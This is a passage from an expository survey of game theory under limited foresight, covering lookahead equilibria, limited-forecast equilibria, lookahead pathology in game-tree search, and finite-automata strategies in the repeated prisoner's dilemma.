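This is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 could have taken 3.20 at move 4. Player 2 passes there because they can see player 1's choice at move 5 but not what follows it, and they expect player 1 to pass for what looks like a payoff of 14.40 to player 1. At move 5, player 1 sees that passing is worth only 3.20. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, note that such surprises occur even when all players look equally far ahead, since the next player looks from a later position. A sight-compatible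 equilibrium is stable only in the sense that no player sees a better move when choosing.

With this evaluation function, the game ends one move earlier for each extra move that both players can see. Players who see only their own move continue until move 6, players who see three moves stop at move 4, and only players who see all six stop at move 1.

### How the evaluation function changes the result

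The pot doubles with each pass, and the taker gets 80% of it. Taking now is therefore worth 20% of the pot at the edge of the lookahead to the current player, and taking one move later is worth 40% of it to the next player. While the end of the game is out of sight, the current player passes if the evaluation function assigns more than 40% of the pot at the edge to the next player and more than 20% to the current player.

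A rule that splits the pot equally meets both conditions, so it leads to the same play as the average. Suppose instead that the rule values the edge as if whoever moves there will take at once. At move 1, this rule gives player 2 only 0.40 for passing at move 2, compared with 0.80 for taking. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to take, and takes first. A pessimistic rule that uses each player's worst final payoff also ends the game at move 1.

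The rule that assumes an immediate take happens to be correct, because it gives each position its value under full backward induction. Players with scores this accurate play as if they had solved the whole game, however few moves ahead they look. The average misleads short-sighted players because it includes endings that players who could see the end of the game would avoid. For example, player 1 gets 25.60 only if player 2 passes at move 6 and accepts 6.40 instead of 12.80.

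Looking further ahead doesn't always make up for poor scores. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Philippe Jehiel, 2003) discusses work from 1980 on game-playing programs in which deeper search sometimes led to worse decisions. Backward induction treats the scores of the positions where the search stops as exact, so it can add errors of its own. Those errors can outweigh the benefit of seeing further if deeper positions aren't sufficiently easier to judge.

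The evaluation function can also be a rule of thumb. In *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz, 2013), a dominoes player who looks one move ahead gets rid of heavy tiles first and opens with the double two. Opening with the double blank could have gained the player 3 points, but only through a line of play that extends more than one move ahead.

### Payoffs that arrive during the game

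In chess and the centipede game, players receive nothing until the game ends. Firms that compete every month earn profits each month, so a firm that looks a few months ahead can add up its profits over those months. Mirrokni and colleagues apply this idea to Cournot's model.

In a simple version with two firms, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces 1/3. Now suppose each firm maximizes the sum of its profit before the rival reacts and its profit after the rival switches to a best response. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r first earns (1 − q − r)q. The rival's best response to q is (1 − q)/2, which leaves the firm with (1 − q)q/2. The sum is highest when 3q + r = 3/2, so if both firms follow this rule, each produces 3/8.

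Total output rises by 12.5%, from 2/3 to 3/4, and the combined gain to firms and consumers rises by 5.5%. Each firm expands because it expects the other to reduce output, but neither does. Unlike a sight-compatible equilibrium, a profile of this kind is not guaranteed to exist in every game, because each player's choice must remain the best lookahead choice against the others' current choices.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who use backward induction on the rounds they can see, and add up only the payoffs in those rounds, always defect. Suppose both can see three rounds, counting the current one. Backward induction from the third round leads both to defect now, and the same reasoning applies again in the next round. Seeing further ahead doesn't change this, because there is still a last visible round to reason back from. These players defect throughout the ten-round game, as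 players who see all ten rounds do. They also defect in a dilemma that never ends, where players who consider all future payoffs can sustain cooperation.

A different evaluation function can reverse this. Suppose players see two rounds and add a score for each unseen round, 3 if nobody has defected yet and 1 otherwise. In the ten-round game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the visible game in rounds 1 to 8. At round 9 the players see the end, and both defect from then on. They earn 26 each instead of 10, but only because they score unseen rounds as if cooperation will continue.

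### Plans that players later drop

*Limited Foresight* (Lilico, 2003) gives an example with a single player. Going down ends the problem with a payoff of 1. Going up gives nothing at first and leads to a second choice, where up gives 2 and down gives 0. After going up twice, the player can't avoid a loss of 3. At the start, the player can see the first two choices but not this loss.

The player goes up, planning to go up again and collect 2. At the second choice, the player sees the loss, goes down instead and ends with 0. The player switches because the horizon has moved forward to include a payoff that wasn't visible when the plan was made, not because the player's preferences have changed.

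A player can also benefit from dropping a plan. Suppose a player in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can see only the current round and the next, and knows that the other player uses a grim trigger. The best plan over those two rounds is to cooperate now and defect in the next, for a total of 8. Defecting at once or cooperating in both rounds yields 6. When the next round arrives, the player makes the same calculation and postpones defecting again, and so never defects.

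Jehiel objects that behaviour based on mistaken plans is unlikely to last. Someone who faced Lilico's problem repeatedly would probably notice that they never go up the second time. They might not know why, but they would stop expecting the 2.

### Correct forecasts over a short horizon

Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, builds players' experience into the definition of equilibrium. Two players take turns choosing actions in a game that never ends, and player i forecasts the nᵢ moves after the current one. The forecast includes the player's own later moves and can differ for each action the player could take now.

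Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, states the definition formally. Let fᵢ(a) be the sequence of moves that player i expects after action a, and let Vᵢ(a, fᵢ(a)) be the average payoff over that horizon. A profile is a limited-forecast equilibrium if two conditions hold whenever player i must move:

1. Player i chooses the action a that maximises Vᵢ(a, fᵢ(a)).
2. For every available action a, fᵢ(a) is exactly what the players' strategies would produce over the next nᵢ moves.

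The second condition also applies to actions that the player doesn't choose and to histories that play never reaches. In Lilico's problem, the player correctly forecasts that they would go down at the second choice. Going up now is therefore worth 0, so the player goes down at once and gets 1.

A player who considers a deviation changes only the current action and takes the forecast of later play as given. This resembles the one-deviation test for subgame perfection, except that the player looks no further than the horizon. When the horizon reaches the end of a finite game, the two tests coincide.

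Jehiel proved that an equilibrium always exists if each player has finitely many actions. Ties aside, one can construct it backward, starting with a table for some distant period. For each action a player might take then, the table lists the moves that will follow, up to the longer of the two horizons. The table determines what that player will choose after each possible action by the other player, which gives the table for the period before.

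Only finitely many such tables are possible, so going back far enough must produce the same table twice for the same player. The periods between the two occurrences form a cycle, and repeating that cycle forever gives strategies and forecasts that match. Letting players remember more doesn't create further equilibria, because the tables depend only on the latest action and the moves still to come.

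Lilico extends the two conditions to games with simultaneous moves, where strategies can depend on the whole history. Suppose both players in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma use trigger strategies, cooperating until either player defects and then defecting forever. Each player can see n rounds, counting the current one. Over those rounds, cooperating brings 3n, while defecting brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total. When players see three rounds, cooperating brings 9 and defecting brings 7, so the trigger strategies form a limited-forecast equilibrium.

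Players defect if they solve the same three rounds as a separate game, because they assume that both will defect in the last visible round, when nothing appears to come after it. Players with correct forecasts know that when that round arrives, they will see further rounds and keep cooperating. Permanent defection is also a limited-forecast equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone loses 1 now and doesn't change later play.

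With correct forecasts, cooperation in the ten-round game unravels from the last round, just as it does under full backward induction. In round 1, a player who sees only rounds 1 to 3 defects even without seeing the end, because the player correctly forecasts defection in rounds 2 and 3 whatever happens in round 1.

The centipede game unravels in the same way when players look only two moves ahead. Player 2 now correctly forecasts a take at move 5, so she takes 3.20 at move 4 instead of ending with 1.60. Player 1 forecasts that and takes at move 3, and the same reasoning repeats back to move 1. The evaluation function no longer matters, because after a pass the players always expect the game to end on the next move. Jehiel reports a similar result for a three-move game, in which players who see one period ahead play the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

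Lilico doubts that the concept suits finite games, because players can know how a game will continue only if they have played it many times. But then it isn't clear why they should look ahead only to the end of the current play and not into the next. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) later defined a separate concept for finite games, in which players are uncertain how far ahead their opponents can see.

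### How limited foresight can force cooperation

In an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, correct forecasts allow cooperation but do not guarantee it. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) assumes that players also guess the payoffs beyond their horizon. A player's guess depends on their state of mind, which varies unpredictably, but equilibrium still requires correct forecasts after every history of play. If each forecast specifies a single action, the player must therefore choose that action in every state of mind.

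A simpler example than Jehiel's model shows how this can rule out permanent defection. Suppose both players see four rounds ahead, and a player's guess about later rounds can add up to 2 to the value of either cooperating or defecting. Against an opponent who always defects, a player earns 4 over the visible rounds by defecting throughout and 3 by cooperating once. A guess that favors cooperating by more than 1 would outweigh this difference, so players would sometimes cooperate and the forecast of permanent defection would be wrong.

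Now suppose the players cooperate, but any departure from this plan triggers three rounds of mutual defection, after which they cooperate again. A departure during the punishment restarts it. While they are cooperating, following the plan earns a player 12 and defecting earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. At the start of a punishment, following the plan earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 and cooperating too early earns 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The advantage of following the plan is larger later in the punishment, so it is always at least 3. The players therefore follow the plan whatever their mood, and their forecasts are correct.

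Permanent trigger strategies fail this test because they prescribe defection forever once someone has defected, and the lead then falls back to 1. The players need a punishment that ends within the moves they can look ahead, because the prospect of renewed cooperation gives them a strong enough reason to carry it out.

The example doesn't rule out every other pattern that includes some defection. According to Lilico, Jehiel proved the stronger result that cooperation can sometimes be the only equilibrium in the repeated dilemma.

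### Payoffs beyond the horizon

In a sight-compatible equilibrium, payoffs that a player can't see affect their choice only through the evaluation function. If the function undervalues the position a good deviation leads to, the player passes up a real gain. If it overvalues a position, the player may pursue a gain that doesn't exist, as Black did by making a queen.

In Jehiel's original limited-forecast equilibrium, payoffs beyond the horizon don't count. A deviation that lowers a player's payoff within the horizon and raises it only afterward never looks attractive, and a punishment that starts beyond the horizon doesn't deter anyone. Suppose the other player in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma responds to a defection by cooperating for two more rounds and then defecting forever. A player who sees three rounds and expects to return to cooperation after defecting once gets 5 + 3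 + 3 = 11 by defecting now and 9 by cooperating, so defecting looks better even though it ends cooperation for good.

Ignoring distant payoffs can also weaken a harmful temptation. Lilico applies limited forecasts to a central bank, with the Bank of England's two-year inflation forecast in mind. A bank that wants higher employment is tempted to create surprise inflation, but if people expect this, inflation rises without the extra jobs. In Lilico's model, changes in employment persist, and the resulting inflation rises as the bank's horizon lengthens. This is probably because a bank that looks further ahead counts more of the later employment gains from a surprise.

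The economist Ariel Rubinstein has criticised both planning over a short horizon and Jehiel's alternative. In some models of planning, players predict their opponents' moves correctly but can be wrong about their own, and Rubinstein asks how others could know what a player will do if the player doesn't. Grossi and Turrini's model avoids this objection because short-sighted players can be wrong about everyone's moves, including their own. Rubinstein's objection to Jehiel's concept is that players take their own later moves as given even though they control them.

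Lilico answers the second objection by proving that Jehiel's equilibria also describe players who plan over the whole horizon but consider only plans they will keep. Knowing which plans they will keep is demanding, though. Lilico also finds it odd that players would know exactly how everyone will act up to the horizon but remember nothing about the payoffs just after it. For example, players who have seen the next three rounds often enough to predict them perfectly have presumably seen the fourth as well.

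## What changes when one player sees further than the other?

In a sight-compatible equilibrium, each player solves the part of the game they can see, assuming the opponent sees all of that part too. A chess master who reasons this way against a beginner will reject a promising attack because of a defence the beginner would never find. Turrini's model, first published in 2016, lets players form beliefs about how far others see and how they score positions, so that players can exploit what others miss.

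### Beliefs about what others can see

B(h) is the part of the tree that the player moving at history h can see. B(h, h′) is the part that this player expects the mover at a later history h′ to see, and B(h, h′, h″) is the part that the player at h thinks the player at h′ expects the player at h″ to see. A similar chain describes beliefs about evaluation functions. Players are right about their own sight, and each visible part in a chain must lie within the one before it. B(h, h′) is therefore always part of B(h), so players can't believe that anyone sees something they don't see themselves.

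A strategy profile is a sight-compatible epistemic solution if each player's move is best by their own evaluation function, given the later moves they expect. They must expect each later player to choose the best move too, given the sight, evaluation function and beliefs they attribute to that player. Turrini proves that such a profile always exists. The solution reduces to a sight-compatible equilibrium if all players believe that the others share their sight and evaluation function, and to backward induction if everyone also sees to the end of the game.

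In Turrini's example, Ann can end the game at g or give the move to Bob. Bob can end it at f or give the move to Charles, who chooses between d and e. Ann likes d best and prefers g to both e and f. She believes Charles will notice only d. She also believes Bob has overlooked d, expects Charles to choose e, and prefers e to f. So Ann gives the move to Bob. She expects Bob to pass it to Charles in the hope of e, and Charles to choose d. If she thought Bob shared her view of Charles, and knew that Bob prefers f to d, she would expect Bob to end the game at f, so she would end it at g.

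The procedure for computing a solution has three steps:

1. For each later position that the mover sees, work out what the player there would do with the sight and beliefs attributed to them. This repeats the whole calculation on a smaller part of the tree, until only end points remain.
2. From each available move, follow the predicted moves to the edge of the mover's sight.
3. Play the move that leads to the best-scoring position, then start again with the next player's actual sight and beliefs.

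Turrini shows that this takes at most about (n log n)² steps in a tree with n histories. The proof assumes that the tree's depth is at most the logarithm of n, which holds when most positions branch into several long continuations. A centipede game is long and thin, so it doesn't meet this assumption. For players who see to the end, the number of belief chains doubles with each extra move, though this hardly matters in a game with six moves.

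### Unequal sight in the centipede

When both players in the six-move centipede see two moves and score positions by averaging over the possible endings, player 1 takes at move 5. The table shows what happens when one of them sees the whole game instead.

| Who sees the whole game | What that player assumes about the other | Game ends at | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | Move 5 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
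| Player 1 | Sees two moves | Move 5 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| Player 1 | Sees the whole game | Move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 | Sees two moves | Move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Player 2 | Sees the whole game | Move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Player 2 doubles their payoff by seeing further if they know that player 1 doesn't. Player 1 gains nothing from seeing further, and loses a great deal by assuming that player 2 does too. When beliefs are correct, only the short-sighted player has a profitable deviation. For example, when player 2 sees the whole game and knows that player 1 doesn't, player 1 could gain by taking at move 3.

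The solution concept doesn't require players' beliefs about each other to be correct. Suppose player 1 sees the whole game and passes, hoping that player 2 is short-sighted. If player 2 also sees the whole game and takes at move 2, player 1 gets 0.20 instead of 0.40. The possible gain from passing is 6.00 and the possible loss is 0.20, so passing has the higher expected payoff if the chance that player 2 is short-sighted exceeds about 3%.

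The rule that players can't believe others see further than they do is harder to defend. A beginner can't see what a grandmaster sees, but usually knows that the grandmaster sees more and may avoid complicated positions for that reason, which Turrini's short-sighted players can't do.

### Exploiting a short-sighted player when information is hidden

In poker, players can't solve the rest of the game separately from what came before, because the value of a bet depends on which hands the player would have bet with earlier. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) studies a fully rational player who faces a short-sighted one in such games. The short-sighted player knows the rational player's strategy and has an evaluation function that scores every position. On each turn, they choose the action with the highest expected score k moves later, assuming they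 will play optimally until then.

Kroer and Sandholm mostly let the rational player commit to a strategy first, because a short-sighted player would have to reason about the whole game to reach an equilibrium. Finding the best commitment is easy if three conditions hold:

- the short-sighted player always knows the exact position;
- k is 1;
- that player breaks ties by a fixed rule or in the way that hurts the rational player most.

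When the short-sighted player looks only one move ahead (k = 1), the scores of the next positions don't depend on the rational player's strategy, so one can list the short-sighted player's best-scoring actions in advance. If the short-sighted player breaks ties by a fixed rule, the rational player only needs to compute a best response. If it breaks ties to hurt the rational player, the remaining game is zero-sum and can be solved efficiently.

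If any of the three conditions fails, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also provide efficient methods for a wide range of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Finding a Nash equilibrium also becomes hard if k is at least 2 or the short-sighted player faces hidden information. It is then at least as hard as finding one for any two-player table of payoffs.

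Kroer and Sandholm prove that friendly tie-breaking makes the problem harder than hostile tie-breaking, using a game built from a logic puzzle. A random draw picks a clause such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The short-sighted player, who is indifferent, picks one of its three parts. The rational player learns only which variable that part concerns, declares the variable true or false, and earns 1 if the part is true. A friendly tie-breaker picks a true part whenever there is one, so the rational player's task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible with a single assignment. Unless every NP problem has an efficient solution, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best result.

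Kroer and Sandholm ran their experiments on two small poker games, with hostile tie-breaking. Kuhn poker has three cards, one round of betting and a game tree of 55 nodes. KJ has two kings, two jacks, two rounds of betting and a tree of 199 nodes. The short-sighted player looked one or two moves ahead and scored each position by its expected value in an equilibrium, plus varying amounts of random error. They averaged each result over at least 1,000 runs.

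In Kuhn poker, a rational first player could exploit an opponent who looked one move ahead, even when the scores were exact. An opponent who looked two moves ahead with exact scores did as well as a fully rational player. At both depths, the rational player's winnings rose steadily as the error in the scores grew. The method doesn't scale far. Most KJ instances took less than 2 seconds, but a poker game with 1,935 nodes was still unsolved after two hours.

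A short-sighted player can lose even when it relies on exact scores from an equilibrium. Suppose that in a zero-sum game, player 1 can enter a side branch where player 2 either ends the game at 0 or returns the move to player 1, who then chooses between winning and losing 100. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stays out because the rest of the game offers more than 0, and player 2 would end the branch at 0. Since play never reaches player 1's last choice, the equilibrium can include a plan to lose 100 there. If player 1 enters, a player 2 who relies on these scores returns the move, expecting to win 100, and player 1 takes the 100 instead. Kroer and Sandholm use a branch like this to show that such losses can be arbitrarily large. This is the same flaw as in the chain's empty threat to fight the shop, and scores from a subgame-perfect equilibrium would avoid it here.

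### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In 2015, Kroer and Sandholm reported that looking two moves ahead in KJ did worse than looking one move ahead when every score contained independent errors. In their 2020 revision, they instead found that looking one move ahead was clearly worse than looking two ahead when errors were small and about as good when they were large.

In other games the effect is well established. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes a program's choices more and more random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game. In these trees, every position is a win for one side, and whenever a player could choose wrongly, m of the available moves are right and n are wrong. The evaluation function's errors are independent. For almost every pattern of errors, and all but finitely many combinations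 of m and n, the chance of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, the same as for a random choice.

Take the simplest such tree, with one right and one wrong move. Suppose the program scores each position at the edge of its search as a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time. Searching one move ahead, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. Searching two moves ahead, it scores the right move as a win only if it judges both of the opponent's replies correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It mistakes the wrong move for a win with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it tosses a coin when both moves look the same, it chooses correctly with a probability of ½(1 + 0.81 − 0.09) = 0.86. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

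| Moves searched | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 90% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 59% |

The deeper the search, the more often both moves receive the same score, so the program increasingly has to guess.

Chess and checkers programs generally improve with depth, as Nau noted. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later explained why, as summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022). Lookahead pathology is strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function gives only a few different scores. In chess, a player who is a rook up usually stays a rook up for several moves, and programs distinguish many degrees of advantage. Still, Nau and colleagues found the pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of the board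 game kalah. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows that a more suitable model of the errors, with scores on a continuous scale, is enough to make the pathology disappear.

Nguyen and Ramanujan found a similar problem in Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program samples many lines of play and averages their results. They studied games where a good position may allow only one good move. If the program spreads its search widely enough, the averages for good and bad moves get closer together as the search deepens, because wins become about equally common after both. Their theorem covers games in which every alternative to the best move loses, and it holds even with a perfect evaluation function. But it requires an extreme setting. For a search of 1,000 positions, the weight on exploring neglected moves must be about 8,500. They also found the effect experimentally in a range of other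 games.

### Effects on the group

Looking ahead may leave the group better or worse off, even when it helps each player choose. Mirrokni and colleagues compare the results of lookahead play with those of Nash equilibrium.

In Cournot's model with two firms, output rises most, by 12.5%, when both firms look two moves ahead. As they look further ahead, the rise settles at 10.9%. Consumers gain from the lower price, but the firms lose because the extra sales don't make up for it.

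Suppose that in the same market, where the price is 1 minus total output, one firm looks further ahead than the other and maximises only its profit after the rival's reply. It produces 1/2, the short-sighted rival responds with 1/4, and the price is 1/4. The far-sighted firm earns 1/8 and its rival 1/16, compared with 1/9 each in the Nash equilibrium. The two outputs are the same as in Heinrich von Stackelberg's model, where a leader moves first and a follower responds. But if both firms reason like the far-sighted one, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

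In auctions for advertising slots on a search page, Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient. Mirrokni and colleagues show that if bidders follow a common bidding rule and consider the most damaging next reply by any one bidder, the slots go to the advertisers who value them most. Lookahead also helps when n players share the cost of the routes they use. Nash play can cost n times the optimum, while players who look k moves ahead pay at most n/k times the optimum, because a player may switch to a cheap route expecting others to follow. For drivers on a congested network, lookahead gives the same kind of guarantee as Nash play. If drivers look two moves ahead, their total delay in equilibrium is at most about 10.5 times the minimum.

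In another class of games, Nash play guarantees a fixed fraction of the best result, but looking two moves ahead guarantees no such fraction. In one example, two players each choose B, T or G. The group gets 12 if both choose B and an arbitrarily large amount if both choose G. Looking two moves ahead, each player expects to earn 6 from B, 4 from T and 5 from G after the other's best reply. Both therefore choose B, and neither makes the reply the other expected. All these guarantees concern worst cases, so we can't infer from them what usually happens.

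### Thinking while the opponent thinks

So far, how far each player sees has been fixed. In chess played with clocks, players see more the longer they think, but their opponent can think during that time too, without using their own clock. Mehmet Mars Seven models this in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*. On each turn, the player to move either makes a move or thinks for one unit of time. Thinking runs down only that player's clock but prepares both players, and players can make only the moves they have prepared enough for.

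In Seven's numerical example, player 1 chooses between a safe move worth 0 and an attack worth 1 if player 2 has no defence. Player 1 has four units of time and player 2 has one. The attack and the defence each take 4 points of preparation. Player 1 gains 2 points per unit of thought, while player 2 gains only 1 point for each unit that player 1 thinks, plus 1 more from player 2's own unit of time.

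| Units player 1 thinks | Player 1's preparation | Player 2's preparation before replying | Player 1's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The attack succeeds only after exactly two units of thought. Before that, player 1 isn't ready to attack, and afterwards player 2 has time to find the defence. In general, an attack can succeed only if it becomes available before player 1's time runs out and before the defence becomes available. In this example, one more unit on player 2's clock would prevent the attack from succeeding, because player 2 could then defend against an attack after two units.

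Attacking after two units is the subgame-perfect choice in a larger game that includes decisions about when to think. Backward induction solves that game because both players can see each other's preparation at all times. Chess players can't see how much their opponents have prepared, so an attacker can't tell when to attack.

### A best move and a proven one

Seven also addresses when player 1 can be sure of having found the best move. Suppose a risky move allows N replies, each of which gives player 1 either 1 or −1, while a safe move is worth 0. Both players examine the replies in the same order, and player 2 can use only replies they have had time to prepare. Player 1 can show that the safe move is better by finding one usable reply that gives −1, but must check every reply player 2 could use to show that the risky move is better.

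Let M₁ and M₂ be the numbers of replies that the players have examined in advance, and T₁ and T₂ the time on their clocks. Player 1 examines r₁ replies per unit of time. Player 2 prepares λ replies per unit while player 1 thinks and r₂ per unit on their own clock. If player 1 moves after t units, player 2 can use the smaller of N and M₂ + λt + r₂T₂ replies. Player 1 can therefore guarantee a proof if and only if, for some t up to T₁,

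M₁ + r₁t ≥ min(N, M₂ + λt + r₂T₂).

It is enough to check this at t = 0 and t = T₁. The "only if" part assumes that player 1 can't rule out a reply without examining it. If neither player has prepared in advance and both always work at the same speed r, the condition becomes N ≤ rT₁, so player 1 needs enough time to examine every reply. Until then, player 2 stays ahead by the number of replies player 2 can examine on their own clock.

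For example, suppose there are six replies and both players examine one per unit. Player 1 has four units and player 2 has one. Player 1 examines four replies and finds no refutation, but player 2 will be able to use five. If the fifth is also harmless, the risky move is player 1's best move against this opponent, although player 1 hasn't proved it. This is true even if the sixth reply is a refutation, in which case backward induction on the full game recommends the safe move.

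Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection require only that a move be a best response, so a lucky guess satisfies them as well as a complete calculation does. Seven's condition concerns what the player has worked out by the time they move. When it fails, player 1 can still play the best move, but may have to do so without knowing it is best.

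## What is stable when strategies run on small machines or thinking costs something?

A player who has found the best strategy may still be unable to carry it out. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting, but has to keep count to do it. Since the mid-1980s, some game theorists have limited the memory a strategy may use, while others have left memory unlimited but reduced a player's payoff for using it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the first approach to Abraham Neyman and the second to Ariel Rubinstein.

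### Nine states cannot count to ten

Both models use finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Each state prescribes an action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's latest action. The machine has no clock and no memory other than its current state. Grim trigger needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects forever.

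Suppose each player's machine in the ten-round game can have at most nine states, and player 2 uses grim trigger. As long as player 1 cooperates, player 2 does too, so player 1's machine receives the same input after every round. If the machine returns to an earlier state before it has defected, it will repeat the same loop and never defect. If it defects at all, it must therefore first do so in a state it has not visited before, and with only nine states, that can happen no later than round 9.

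Defecting first in round 9 earns 30, the same as cooperating throughout, and defecting earlier earns less. The pair of grim triggers is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium. Choosing a machine at random doesn't help either player, because the expected payoff is an average of payoffs that are all 30 or less. A tenth state would break the equilibrium, because a ten-state machine can cooperate in nine states, defect in the tenth, and earn 32.

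Other cooperative pairs are stable only under a tighter limit on the number of states. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, a machine with five states can defect every fifth round. It earns 5 in round 5, 0 in round 6 when tit for tat retaliates, 5 in round 10 and 3 in each of the other seven rounds, for a total of 31. Compared with constant cooperation, the first defection and the retaliation lower its total by 1, but the second defection raises it by 2 because no round is left for retaliation. A pair of tit-for-tat machines is therefore stable in this game only if players have at most four states.

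In the six-move centipede, limiting only player 2 to two states is enough to make passing to the end a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 moves three times, and the only profitable deviation from always passing is to pass twice and then take, which requires three states. With two states, player 2 must take by move 4 or never take, and taking at move 4 earns 3.20, compared with 6.40 for always passing. Player 1 already prefers to pass when player 2 always passes.

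### Cooperation between machines that can count

Neyman's result, published as *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), is much stronger than the nine-state example. As stated in Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, it says that for any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and the limit on each player's machine is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. For k = 10, the dilemma used here has an equilibrium in which players average at least 2.9 per round, even with machines of up to T¹⁰ states, although T states are enough to count every round.

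Grim triggers alone can't produce this, because machines this large can easily cooperate until the last round and then defect. Neyman's equilibria give the machines something to remember besides the round number. As Halpern and Pass describe the idea, the players make random moves for a short time and then have to remember what happened, which takes many states.

A short stretch of random moves is enough to fill a machine's memory. Twenty random choices between two actions have about a million possible outcomes. A machine that needs a separate state for each possible record uses about a million states to remember the moves, and would need a million times T to count the rounds as well. If the limit is a million states, these twenty moves leave none for counting, and they hardly affect the average payoff in a game of 10,000 rounds.

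Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1994 to machines whose size grows faster than any power of T. In the version in Neyman's survey, the limit on the smaller machine must grow without bound, but its logarithm must become small compared with T. The other machine can be any size. The result also applies to games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibria can produce almost any average payoffs possible in the game, provided each player gets at least what they could secure against hostile opponents.

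The ten-round game is a small example of why limiting one player is enough. Let player 1 have at most seven states and player 2 any number. Player 1 uses grim trigger, and player 2 does the same but always defects in round 10. Player 2 earns 32, the most anyone can get against grim trigger, and player 1 earns 27. Player 1 would earn only 26 by defecting first in round 7, and seven states are too few to delay defection further. With eight states, player 1 could defect from round 8 and earn 28, so these strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

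Cooperation disappears again if both machines are large enough. Neyman notes that once their sizes grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as without a limit. A machine with a separate state for every sequence of moves the opponent could have made can carry out any strategy. In the ten-round game this takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 states, far fewer than the 349,525 histories, because the machine's own past moves follow from the opponent's.

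A player also needs a very large advantage in memory to exploit it. In repeated matching pennies, a machine with n states can repeat any sequence of n moves, and its owner can pick one of the 2ⁿ sequences at random. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that if the logarithm of the number of states in the opponent's machine is small compared with n, the owner does about as well as by tossing a coin each round. An opponent's machine with well over 2ⁿ states can try out patterns until it finds the one that fits, then win every round after that.

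The theorem has weaknesses as an explanation of human cooperation. Halpern and Pass object that its equilibria use complicated strategies and large machines, and so don't explain why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this approach for obtaining cooperation by using up the machine's states on a complex pattern, which any noise would disrupt. The nine-state example is easier to believe, but it needs a limit on states that is smaller than the number of rounds.

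### Threats that nobody uses

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) lets players in an infinitely repeated game use machines with as many states as they like, but assumes they prefer fewer. They care first about their average payoff per round, and between two machines with the same average payoff, they choose the smaller. Rubinstein interprets this preference as meaning that each state needs a tiny amount of upkeep in every round, whether or not the machine uses it.

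If two players use grim triggers, neither machine ever enters its punishment state. A player can drop that state, cooperate unconditionally and get the same average payoff with one state instead of two. But then the other player can defect in every round without being punished. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is a pair of tit-for-tat machines, for the same reason. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that people let decay when they don't use them.

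A threat can survive if the machine also needs the threatening state for something else. Suppose each player uses a two-state machine. In the waiting state, it defects until the other player cooperates, then moves to the giving state, where it cooperates once and returns to waiting. If one machine starts in the waiting state and the other in the giving state, the players take turns exploiting each other and, with the payoffs used here, average 2.5 each.

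A player who defects when it is their turn to cooperate earns 1 per round from then on, because the other machine keeps waiting. A one-state machine that always cooperates averages 1.5, and one that always defects averages 1. Each player therefore needs both states, and neither can average more than 2.5.

Rubinstein's solution requires that neither player would want to change machines at any stage of play, including after an opening phase has ended. Play then follows a cycle that repeats forever, and each machine must be in a different state in each round of the cycle. The players must also change actions at the same time. If player 1's action changes while player 2's stays the same, player 2 is using an extra state to count, and could drop it by treating player 1's change as the signal instead.

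The cycle must therefore either contain only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or consist of the players taking turns exploiting each other. If the cycle includes mutual cooperation, a player who defects can only send the other machine to a different point in the same cycle, because that machine has no states outside it. Rubinstein proves that some deviation of this kind always benefits the player who makes it, which leaves only permanent defection and various patterns of taking turns. In the game used here, the highest equal payoff falls from 3 per round to 2.5.

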